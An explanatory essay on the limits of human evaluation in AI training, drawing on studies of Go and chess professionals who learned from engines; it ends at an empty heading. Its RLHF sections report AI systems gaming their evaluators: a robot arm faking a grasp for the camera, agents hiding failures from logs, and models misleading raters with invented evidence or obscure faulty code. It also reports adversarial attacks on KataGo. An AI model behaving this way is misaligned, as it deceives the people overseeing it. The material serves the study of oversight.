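# Does strong AI raise the limit of human understanding and evaluation?

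## Why the limits of human judgement matter for training AI

AI companies train and check their systems partly by human judgement. People compare a model's outputs and mark the better ones, and training then shifts the model towards outputs of that kind. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. AI systems now produce a lot of work that most people cannot check, such as long programs and research-level mathematics, and AI safety researchers have looked for ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them. Much of that research holds human ability constant while AI ability grows. But the people judging outputs now work with the same AI systems, which can teach them, point out mistakes, or give them proofs that a computer has already checked. Human ability may therefore be growing too, and how much and how fast it grows matters for safety.

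An evaluator is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is correct, good or safe. A rater is an evaluator paid to label outputs for a study or for training.

### Learning from human feedback

The usual way to turn such judgements into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind, shows the steps in a simple case. A simulated robot had to learn a backflip, starting from random movements. From time to time, a person watched two short clips and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. Software then looked for a scoring rule, now called a reward model, that would explain the person's picks, and the robot practised by trial and error to score well under it. As the robot improved, the person compared new clips and the rule became more accurate. The robot learned the backflip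 from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

Developers train language models in much the same way, with written answers in place of clips. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used a method close to the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. They sampled several outputs for each input, and contractors rated them. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and further training pushed the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Developers use a reward model because no company could pay people to rate every output that training generates.

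RLHF relies on people usually needing less time and skill to judge work than to produce it. For example, people who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. OpenAI found that agents trained on human comparisons sometimes reached superhuman performance in the games and simulations it tried, so people can supervise a system that is better at a task than they are. It is unclear how much better the system can get before they can no longer supervise it.

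Human raters still help train the newest models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do to improve its models. Developers also use AI raters, but they still use human input to train those raters and human judgements to test them, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of people who check facts in AI output. The limits of human judgement therefore still affect models trained with AI raters.

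### How training can reward a flaw that raters cannot see

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes human feedback as sometimes inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Inconsistency is the least serious of these problems, because random disagreements tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. But when most raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns their error.

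*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes the limits of an evaluator's judgement by sorting all the inputs the evaluator might face into groups, where two inputs share a group if the evaluator cannot tell them apart. The evaluator responds the same way to every input in a group. If two programs look equally good to a rater but one has a security hole, both get the same score, and nothing in training discourages the hole. Training rewards a flaw when it comes with something the rater likes. For example, the flawed program may be shorter, or a false summary may read more smoothly than the true one. The rater then prefers the flawed version, and training makes the model produce more like it. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having any concept of deception.

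In one of the 2017 experiments, OpenAI tried to train a robot to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easy to judge. This gave the evaluators more information without changing their ability.

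*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical paper, analyses what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what an AI has done. In its examples, an agent types commands into a computer and the evaluator reads a log of the results. An agent that hides its failures from the log looks more successful than it is, and RLHF can favour this behaviour, which the paper calls "deceptive inflation". If the evaluator is sceptical by default, the agent may instead fill the log with detail that the evaluator would rather not have, just to avoid a low mark for good work. Both failures occur because the evaluator lacks information, so a more intelligent evaluator with the same log would not necessarily do better.

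Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF produces such effects in practice. They distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and how the automatic stand-in for the rater scores it. Training acts directly on the score. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and hired people to judge the outputs from before and after training. Raters had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program.

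After RLHF, raters' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for answers to reading questions, depending on which of two reward models the researchers had used, but correctness barely changed. The share of programs that raters misjudged rose from 31.3% before RLHF to 45.7% after it. The trained models wrote programs that were harder to read, and some of the faulty ones still passed every test the raters wrote. On the reading questions, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

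The raters judged in a hurry, and would presumably have found more of the errors with more time. For the programs, the researchers also built the reward themselves. To imitate raters who run only a couple of simple tests, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available. This reward agreed with the human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another, so it was a reasonable imitation. The result shows that the effect can arise without anyone designing a reward to produce it, but not how large the effect is in today's commercial models.

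### The fixed-evaluator assumption

Scalable oversight is the field that tries to deal with this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines the field's question as whether an overseer with limited abilities can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources. Google DeepMind prefers the name amplified oversight because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also suggest merely checking a large number of items. Most proposals use AI to help the evaluator. One model may write a critique explaining what is wrong with another model's work. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

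People want AI most where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that same judgement to know whether they can trust the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call this a "dependency trap".

The severity of this problem depends on what one assumes about human evaluators. The fixed-evaluator assumption has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, human ability to evaluate stays constant while AI improves. In the weak form, it may rise, but more slowly than AI ability.

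McAleese and colleagues come close to stating the strong form. Their paper opens with the claim that the human capacity to evaluate output correctly "fundamentally" limits RLHF, and near the end they write that language models will keep improving but "human intelligence will not." Other papers build the assumption into their mathematics. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assigns a capability number to the judge and to each of two AI advisers, and sets the judge's below the stronger adviser's. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that early work on debate assumed a human who could solve only problems in the class P, roughly those a computer can solve in a manageable number of steps, and an AI that could solve problems in PSPACE, a class most theorists believe is much larger. In research on "learning to defer", where a program decides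 which cases to answer and which to pass to a person, the standard approach treats people as what Jain and colleagues call "static oracles", fixed sources of labels whose accuracy the system may measure but does not change. Jain and colleagues object to this, and their own raters improved with practice.

A theorist who holds a quantity fixed in a formal model to prove something is not predicting that it will stay fixed. But conclusions drawn from the model still depend on that assumption, and it is easy to forget that the assumption was a simplification.

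OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) uses the assumption in a brief argument. It argues that current alignment techniques rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are, so the techniques will not carry over to such systems. The argument with its missing steps filled in is as follows.

1. Training on human feedback is only as good as the evaluation behind it.
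2. AI ability keeps growing, and the outputs become harder to evaluate as it grows.
3. Evaluators do not improve (strong form), or they improve too slowly to keep up (weak form).
4. Therefore, at some level of AI ability, evaluators can no longer reliably tell good outputs from bad ones, and oversight that depends on them fails.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because a model trained on partly mistaken labels might still learn what the labels were meant to convey. Researchers study this possibility under the name weak-to-strong generalisation, and OpenAI's plan included generalisation to tasks that people cannot supervise. But the model has to be able to distinguish the errors from what the labels were meant to convey. When the errors are systematic, a model can also fit the labels by learning to imitate the rater, and evidence from Wen and colleagues suggests that training sometimes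 has this result.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. Any group of evaluators who get better at judging AI output is a counterexample to its strong form, and the raters in the Google DeepMind study are already one. The weak form could still be true. Suppose that AI ability rises by ten points a year on some scale and evaluators' ability by eight. The gap widens by two points every year and will eventually exceed any margin that the relative ease of judging provides, so the evaluators' improvement only delays the failure.

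The weak form, that people improve more slowly than AI, does not guarantee failure either. If the gap widens by two points in one year, one in the next, half a point in the year after and so on, its total growth never exceeds four points, and oversight that can tolerate that growth still works. Failure is guaranteed only if the gap eventually exceeds what the methods of oversight can bridge.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that an AI's advantage over people will probably lie less in raw computation than in facts about the world that people have not learned, and that theories of oversight should therefore centre on learning. If that is right, people could close part of the gap by learning those facts, whereas they could not learn to carry out a billion operations a second. They would still need some way of knowing that what the AI taught them was true.

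OpenAI has moved some way from the strong form. In November 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Those limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human capabilities grow (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A limit that depends on human capabilities in this way makes sense only if those capabilities can grow.

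### Four things that might improve

The term "human capabilities" is too broad to be useful here. It covers at least four things that might improve as AI gets stronger, and evidence that one improves is often not evidence that another does.

Unaided ability is how well a person judges or performs without AI. Aided ability is how well the same person judges when an AI assistant supplies critiques, evidence or answers. Certification is assurance, from a mechanical check, that a result is correct, whether or not anyone has followed the argument. Understanding is knowing why the result holds, which people show by explaining it, adapting it and applying it to new cases.

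Suppose an AI gives a mathematician a long proof with a mistake on page 40. If she finds the mistake alone, she has used her unaided ability. If she finds it only after reading a second AI's critique of that page, her aided ability is higher than her unaided ability, but she may be no better at checking the next manuscript alone. The first AI then repairs the proof and rewrites it in Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check every step. When the check succeeds, she has certification of the statement as written in Lean, perhaps without having read any of the argument. Understanding is separate, and she has it if she can explain why the theorem is true and apply the idea to a related problem.

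McAleese and colleagues say that human intelligence will not improve, yet in the same paper they build AI critics to help people find bugs. This is coherent because they take unaided ability to be fixed and hope to raise aided ability. However, an evaluator who judges well only with an AI's help is exposed to that AI's mistakes. Certification avoids this exposure but covers a narrower range of claims. A program can check a proof, but there is no agreed formal statement of "this is kind advice" for it to check.

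### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Researchers can measure aided ability by comparing how often people judge correctly with an assistant to how often they did so alone. But a person can raise her score without judging at all, by agreeing with an AI that is usually right.

It helps to split the score in two. Let *p* be the AI's own accuracy, the share of items on which it gives the right answer. Then:

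overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy where the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy where the AI is wrong)

The second accuracy, the error-catching rate, is the share of items the AI gets wrong that the evaluator still judges correctly. It can differ greatly from the total accuracy. In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a person has to judge whether each answer is right.

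| | Judged correctly where the AI is right (80 items) | Judged correctly where the AI is wrong (20 items) | Overall (100 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Person with AI help | 76 | 3 | 79 |
| Always agreeing with the AI | 80 | 0 | 80 |

With help, the person's overall accuracy rises by one point, but she catches three errors instead of eight. The strategy in the last row, which approves every answer, has the best score but catches no errors. It would be worthless as a training signal because it gives the model no information about which answers were better.

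An evaluator beats the last row only if she catches more errors than the number of good answers she rejects. Alone, she catches 8 errors and rejects 10 good answers, so she scores 2 below the 80 she would have got by always agreeing with the AI. With help, she catches 3 and rejects 4, and scores 1 below. This standard is demanding when the AI is good, and Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether methods of oversight outperform simple deference to the model. However, the standard treats all mistakes alike. If the 20 wrong answers include a dangerous one, an evaluator who catches 8 of them may be more useful than one who always agrees, even though always agreeing scores two points higher.

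The comparison also depends on *p*. If the person's two rates stay as they are in the table but the AI is right only half the time, she scores about 64% alone, 55% with help, and 50% by always agreeing. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the order reverses, with 85% alone, 91% with help, and 95% for always agreeing. Only the mixture of items has changed. (Real people would adjust to a better or worse AI, so the true figures would differ.) This matters for interpreting the experiments, because in many studies of debate the comparison condition is a single AI adviser whom the researchers assign to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. Always deferring does well with a deployed model that is usually right, but Recchia and colleagues note that it does badly under this design.

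For these reasons, the more informative studies report the two rates separately, as Jain and colleagues do for their fact-checkers. Wen and colleagues cover one of the two rates by reporting the share of wrong answers that raters accepted. On the reading task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other, so the error-catching rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9% and from 53.3% to 29.8%.

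## How Go professionals improved after AlphaGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a player captures stones by enclosing them completely. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go programs, which players call engines, have since become far stronger than any professional, and professionals train with them every day.

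This makes Go a good test of the strong form of the fixed-evaluator assumption. Choosing a move means judging which of the possible positions is best, so better moves are evidence of better judgement. Professionals are not allowed to use an engine during a match, so their moves show unaided ability. Game records also go back decades before engines overtook people.

### Seventy years of professional moves

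In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues scored more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They started in 1950 because the modern rules date from that year, according to Scientific American. They scored only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work suggested that most learning from AI takes place.

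For each human move, an engine called KataGo picked its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two. The Decision Quality Index (DQI) of the human move is then

DQI = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the human move)

with both win rates in percent. If the engine's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the move scores 97. KataGo generated 10,000 hypothetical game patterns for each decision, or 58 billion in total.

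The researchers estimated the quality of moves in each year, adjusting for differences between individual players. To their surprise, quality hardly rose from 1950 to 2016. After 2016 and 2017 it rose steeply. Someone who had studied this record in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that human judgement in Go had reached its limit. Generations of full-time professionals had studied one another's games with little improvement on this measure, but professionals like them improved within a few years of having stronger AI to learn from.

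Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from all earlier recorded games. They took the number of the first move that produced a new sequence and subtracted it from 60, so a game that first departs at move 10 scores 50. This score tends to fall over time because the stock of known sequences keeps growing. It jumped after superhuman engines arrived, which means players were departing from earlier games sooner.

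The quality of these departures changed too. The researchers fitted a regression to all the moves, controlling for the player and the move number. Its coefficients give the following average DQI, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

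Before 2016, a move that left the known sequences lowered a player's winning probability by about 0.6 percentage points more than an ordinary move did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1 points. The gains are small on each move but add up. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so 0.6 points per move comes to about 18 points.

The paper's title attributes the improvement to novelty, but the table only weakly supports this. Each game has only one first novel move among the 60, so the extra improvement on those moves raises the average by less than 0.01 points, compared with 0.6 for the general rise. Novelty might still matter indirectly if abandoning the old sequences leads to positions that players handle better, but the regression does not test this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

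### Separating the effect of AI from other causes

Professional Go could have improved after 2016 for reasons unrelated to engines, such as better schools or an unusually gifted generation. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out such explanations in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They examined the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals.

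The turning point was February 2017, when an update to the program Leela gave the public its first Go engine stronger than the best professional. DeepMind had published a paper about AlphaGo but had not released the program, so for almost a year players knew that superhuman Go was possible but had no such engine to train with. The quality of their moves stayed roughly level during that time and began to climb once Leela was available.

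Before the release, professionals' moves had a winning probability that was on average 2.47 percentage points lower than that of the best move by Leela Zero, a later engine used as the benchmark. After the release, this gap shrank by an average of 0.76 points, or about 30%, and by as much as 1.3 points. The improvement was gradual, as one would expect if players were studying. They had been gaining 0.007 points per quarter before the release, and they gained a further 0.116 points per quarter after it.

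Professionals also made fewer and smaller errors. The number of moves that lowered a player's winning probability by ten points or more fell by 34%, and the largest drop in a game shrank by 22%.

Several comparisons suggest that the engines caused the improvement. Players' moves matched the engine's first choice more often. Players younger than 27, whom the researchers expected to take up engines more readily, had been playing about as well as older players by this measure, but after February 2017 they improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more. Professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where there was less interest in AlphaGo and where, according to an expert the researchers interviewed, people regard Go as an art form. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an earlier program that was weaker than professionals, brought no improvement, so the 2017 gains probably came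 from the strength of the new engines and not simply from having a computer to practise with.

Choi and colleagues could not see which players used an engine or how much, and they had no control group of professionals without access to engines. Older players used engines too, so comparing the age groups understates the total effect. Young people may also learn faster from any source, but that would not explain why the gap between the age groups appeared only in 2017. Together, that gap and the decades of flat performance before 2016 are strong evidence that professionals learned from engines.

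Players at every level benefited. The best tenth reduced their gap to the engine by up to 45% and the weakest fifth by up to 49%.

### Memorised openings or better judgement

A professional could score better by memorising an engine's opening moves and playing them back. Lee Sedol fears something like this. In an *MIT Technology Review* article, he compares it to copying from an answer key (quoted on a chess forum by towforce, 2026, *Article*).

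There is certainly some memorisation. In a second paper, *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues counted the standard patterns that professionals play in the corners early in a game, defined as the first eight alternating moves there. The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total before 2017 and 37% soon afterwards. The pattern that became the most popular had hardly ever appeared before, and it quickly reached 18.7%. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later parts of the game, as people do when they have prepared the beginning in advance.

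This convergence is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. They looked at the order of moves on the whole board, and players can combine a few popular corner patterns in many ways.

Shin and colleagues ran five tests of whether memorisation could account for their results. Three of them concern the quality of moves.

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves also improved after 2016.
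- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, so players could hardly have memorised the right reply. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's preferred moves, where a memorised sequence would break off. These replies improved too.

The other two tests concern novelty. Novel moves came earlier even when the researchers counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice. They also came earlier when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the historical record, so that a player who repeated one of those sequences no longer counted as original.

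These results rule out the crudest version of the objection, that players merely recite whole sequences, but not subtler versions. An engine displays several good moves with their winning probabilities, so a player can memorise its second choice and pass the first test. A position can also be new as a whole but contain a corner the player knows well. Players also prepare for likely deviations. In a 2019 interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, said he used an engine to predict his opponents' early moves.

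Choi and colleagues found that younger players improved more than older players by 0.203 points per move in the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 points per move when averaged over the first 180. This implies a difference of about 0.02 points per move for moves 31 to 180, a tenth of the difference in the opening. Winning probability may understate progress late in the game, because a player who is already far ahead can waste several points of territory with almost no effect on the chance of winning. Even so, most of the improvement these studies measured was in the opening, with a smaller gain in the middle game.

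Players describe doing more than memorizing the AI's moves but less than fully understanding them. Shin Jin-seo goes through KataGo's suggestions every morning and moves the stones around to work out the reasons for them. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says (Fanatical Futurist, 2026). The engine evaluates moves and shows likely continuations but doesn't explain them. The article that towforce quotes reports that even leading professionals do not understand all of the engines' moves. Researchers have since tried to extract concepts they could teach to chess players from AlphaZero, a related DeepMind program.

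Go professionals probably understand the game better now, since they choose better moves in positions they have never seen. But this could also be because their intuition has improved in ways they cannot put into words. That would improve their unaided judgement but would not help them explain why a move is good.

### The engine as a yardstick

Both research teams used an engine to grade players who had been learning from engines, so a player who picks up an engine's habits will score better even where those habits make no difference to the result. The teams used different engines, KataGo and Leela Zero, and reached much the same answer. This is somewhat reassuring, but such engines are trained in similar ways and may share the same errors.

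Game results are a more independent check than the engine's scores. Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After controlling for rank and other differences, they attributed an increase of 2.4 percentage points to the period after Leela's release. Better opening moves, as scored by the engine, accounted for about 19% of that increase. So the engine's scores do reflect something that helps people beat other people, although other factors explain most of the younger players' added advantage.

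Choi and colleagues graded every game with the same May 2020 version of Leela Zero. A shrinking gap to that version shows that people improved, but not that they were gaining on the newest engines, which were improving at the same time. The weak form of the fixed-evaluator assumption, that AI improves faster than people do, could therefore still be true.

### How far behind people still are

The two sets of graded games end in 2019 and 2021, so they cannot show whether the improvement continued. More recently, Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reported that over 37% of Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's choice. Shin and colleagues found a 40% match for professionals in general, but only over the first 60 moves, where agreement is probably easier, so the two figures are hard to compare.

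A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of the gap between professionals and AI. Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in each, a head start worth about 17 points according to Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he was thinking. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

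KataGo still outplayed him in the games he won. It recovered roughly 12 points of his head start in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third, but he protected enough of his lead to win. In the second game he chose a long standard sequence that settled much of the board early, and in the third he avoided fights. After losing the first game, he had stopped imitating AI and gone back to his own style, according to Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다* (roughly, "I played my own Go instead of imitating AI", 2026). Two wins by one player are thin evidence about how people should learn from engines, but they fit the view that copying an engine's moves is of limited use to someone who cannot follow them up as well as the engine does.

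Guancha also cites a report in the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* that KataGo had previously beaten professionals overwhelmingly at the same two-stone handicap. The result could therefore mean that the best human play has advanced, or it could reflect different playing conditions. Lantz points out in *go lives* that professionals' earlier games against engines were mostly casual, with about a minute per move and no serious prize money. Without a handicap, professionals have no realistic chance. Choi and colleagues put the best human players at around 3,800 Elo, a rating based on game results, and recent engines far above 4,000.

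### People who beat a superhuman engine

One exception came from researchers at MIT, UC Berkeley and the Fund for Alignment Research, who trained a program solely to beat KataGo. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes an early version, which got KataGo to treat the game as won too soon and end it while KataGo was behind. The program was not good at Go, and even an average human player could have countered its moves.

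*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, later revised) reports a more serious weakness. The attacking program leads KataGo to build a chain of stones that closes into a ring, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method from the program's games. In early 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against an engine built on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. The method also worked against other leading engines.

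This case is closer to the evaluator's problem than the rest of the Go evidence. Professionals who train with KataGo learn to agree with it more often, which does not help them notice where it is wrong. Pelrine learned from a program that other researchers had built to find KataGo's errors. He understood one kind of error well enough to produce and exploit it himself in new games, even though KataGo plays ordinary Go far better than he does. But he had not found it alone, and he knew of no other kind. The search also required repeated games against KataGo and a scoring rule that settles who has won, and neither is available for most of the work AI does.

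The discovery also casts some doubt on using engines to measure human play, since an engine that evaluates ringed groups incorrectly would also misrate human moves around them. Such positions are rare in ordinary games, so the effect on the studies of professionals is probably small.

Attempts to repair the engines have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with further variations on the ring.

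## What chess players have learned from engines

Go professionals study an engine's moves and have to work out the reasons for themselves. In chess, researchers have tried to extract some of the reasons behind an engine's moves and teach them to people. Chess players have also used computers for longer than Go players. They have trained with them since the late 1970s, and some have competed in teams with an engine since 1998. The results of those teams show how a person's contribution changes as the engine gets stronger.

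### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations and chooses a move without explaining it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have.

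Schut and colleagues write M for the machine's knowledge and H for human knowledge. Most research on interpreting neural networks stays within the overlap of the two, but they wanted to find M − H, the knowledge that only the machine has. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on and use to solve a task, and assume that each concept corresponds to a direction inside the network. For any position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. Another list of the same length, *v*, gives the concept's direction. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives *v* · *z*, which measures how strongly the concept is present.

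The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separates the two versions emerged late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers then looked for the simplest *v* that is at least as strongly present in the preferred line as in the inferior ones:

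minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's activity after *t* moves of the preferred line and of an inferior line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. Minimising that sum pushes most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few features. A list of all zeros would satisfy the inequality trivially, so a working version has to exclude it. The minimisation is a convex optimisation problem, so computers can solve it without stopping at a second-best answer. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

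Many of the resulting candidate concepts are useless for teaching, because they describe familiar ideas or fit only a single position. To filter them, the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of those positions, tested it on the others, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

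The next filter was for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's, and computed the main directions of the network's activity for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the two sets of directions:

novelty = (error using the human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

They kept a concept only if this score was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. Many of the rejected candidates were never useful ideas, so this rate doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. A positive score also doesn't prove that an idea is new to people, since it may be missing from grandmasters' games because they know it and reject it.

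Finally, the researchers searched for more positions where the inequality holds for a surviving concept and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four of the world's strongest players took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

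| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players did better, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Their own counts imply a larger error of at least 0.3, but the gain is still unlikely to be due to luck alone.

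The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same test. The researchers made this comparison with the student networks but not with people. Four players are enough to show that some grandmasters can do better on such puzzles after brief study, but too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts or whether weaker players could learn them.

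It is also unclear whether solving similar puzzles counts as understanding. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 and retreated to e3 when Black attacked it with a pawn move to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. After studying this line, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained what it provoked. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first and two of four afterwards.

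One grandmaster could explain another concept, gaining space even if it means giving up material, but did not always apply it. In the first round, the player found AlphaZero's move and later explained that White could take its time because Black had no active moves. In the last round, the player rejected AlphaZero's move in a related position because Black could try to hold on to extra material. Some players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one.

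The grandmasters could therefore explain particular moves and sometimes find similar ones, which is part of understanding. The scores do not measure whether they could state the general idea behind a set of puzzles. Even Schut and colleagues are unsure exactly what the puzzles in the bishop example have in common.

The players may also have missed AlphaZero's moves because they overlooked a critical move later in the line. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues that this often happens even when people know the relevant idea. For example, the bishop move works partly because of where one pawn stands at the end of a five-move sequence. If the post is right, some of AlphaZero's advantage comes from calculation, which people cannot learn to match, so they have less to learn than M − H suggests.

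The method would be harder to use with a language model. AlphaZero's search ranks alternative moves, and its moves are a good answer key because it plays far better than any person. If a language model drafts legal arguments, researchers have no comparably reliable way to rank the drafts. People who learned from the model's own answers would pick up its mistakes along with its insights.

### Training against chess computers

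Most players have learned from machines by playing against them. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, measured the effect by comparing Western Europe, where chess computers went on sale in 1977, with the Soviet Union, where they were practically unavailable until 1989. The data cover about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 Elo points. This small gain would raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent without access from 50% to about 51.6%. But the estimate averages over everyone in a region, including people who never used a chess computer, so the effect on users was probably larger. Western players pulled ahead only after 1977, and their advantage disappeared after 1989, so a permanent difference between the regions is unlikely to explain the gain.

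The benefit went mainly to players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time. It was also larger in countries with fewer chess events per player, where people had fewer chances to practise against one another.

Training with a machine also had a drawback. When an opponent made a serious mistake, players with access to chess computers took less advantage of it than players without. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to computers not having the lapses that tired or distracted people do, which gives those who train with them less practice at exploiting such lapses. They suggest that a training program might work better if it occasionally blundered like a person. Evaluators could have a similar problem, because someone who learns from an AI that is nearly always right gets little practice at noticing its mistakes.

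### Four decades of elite chess

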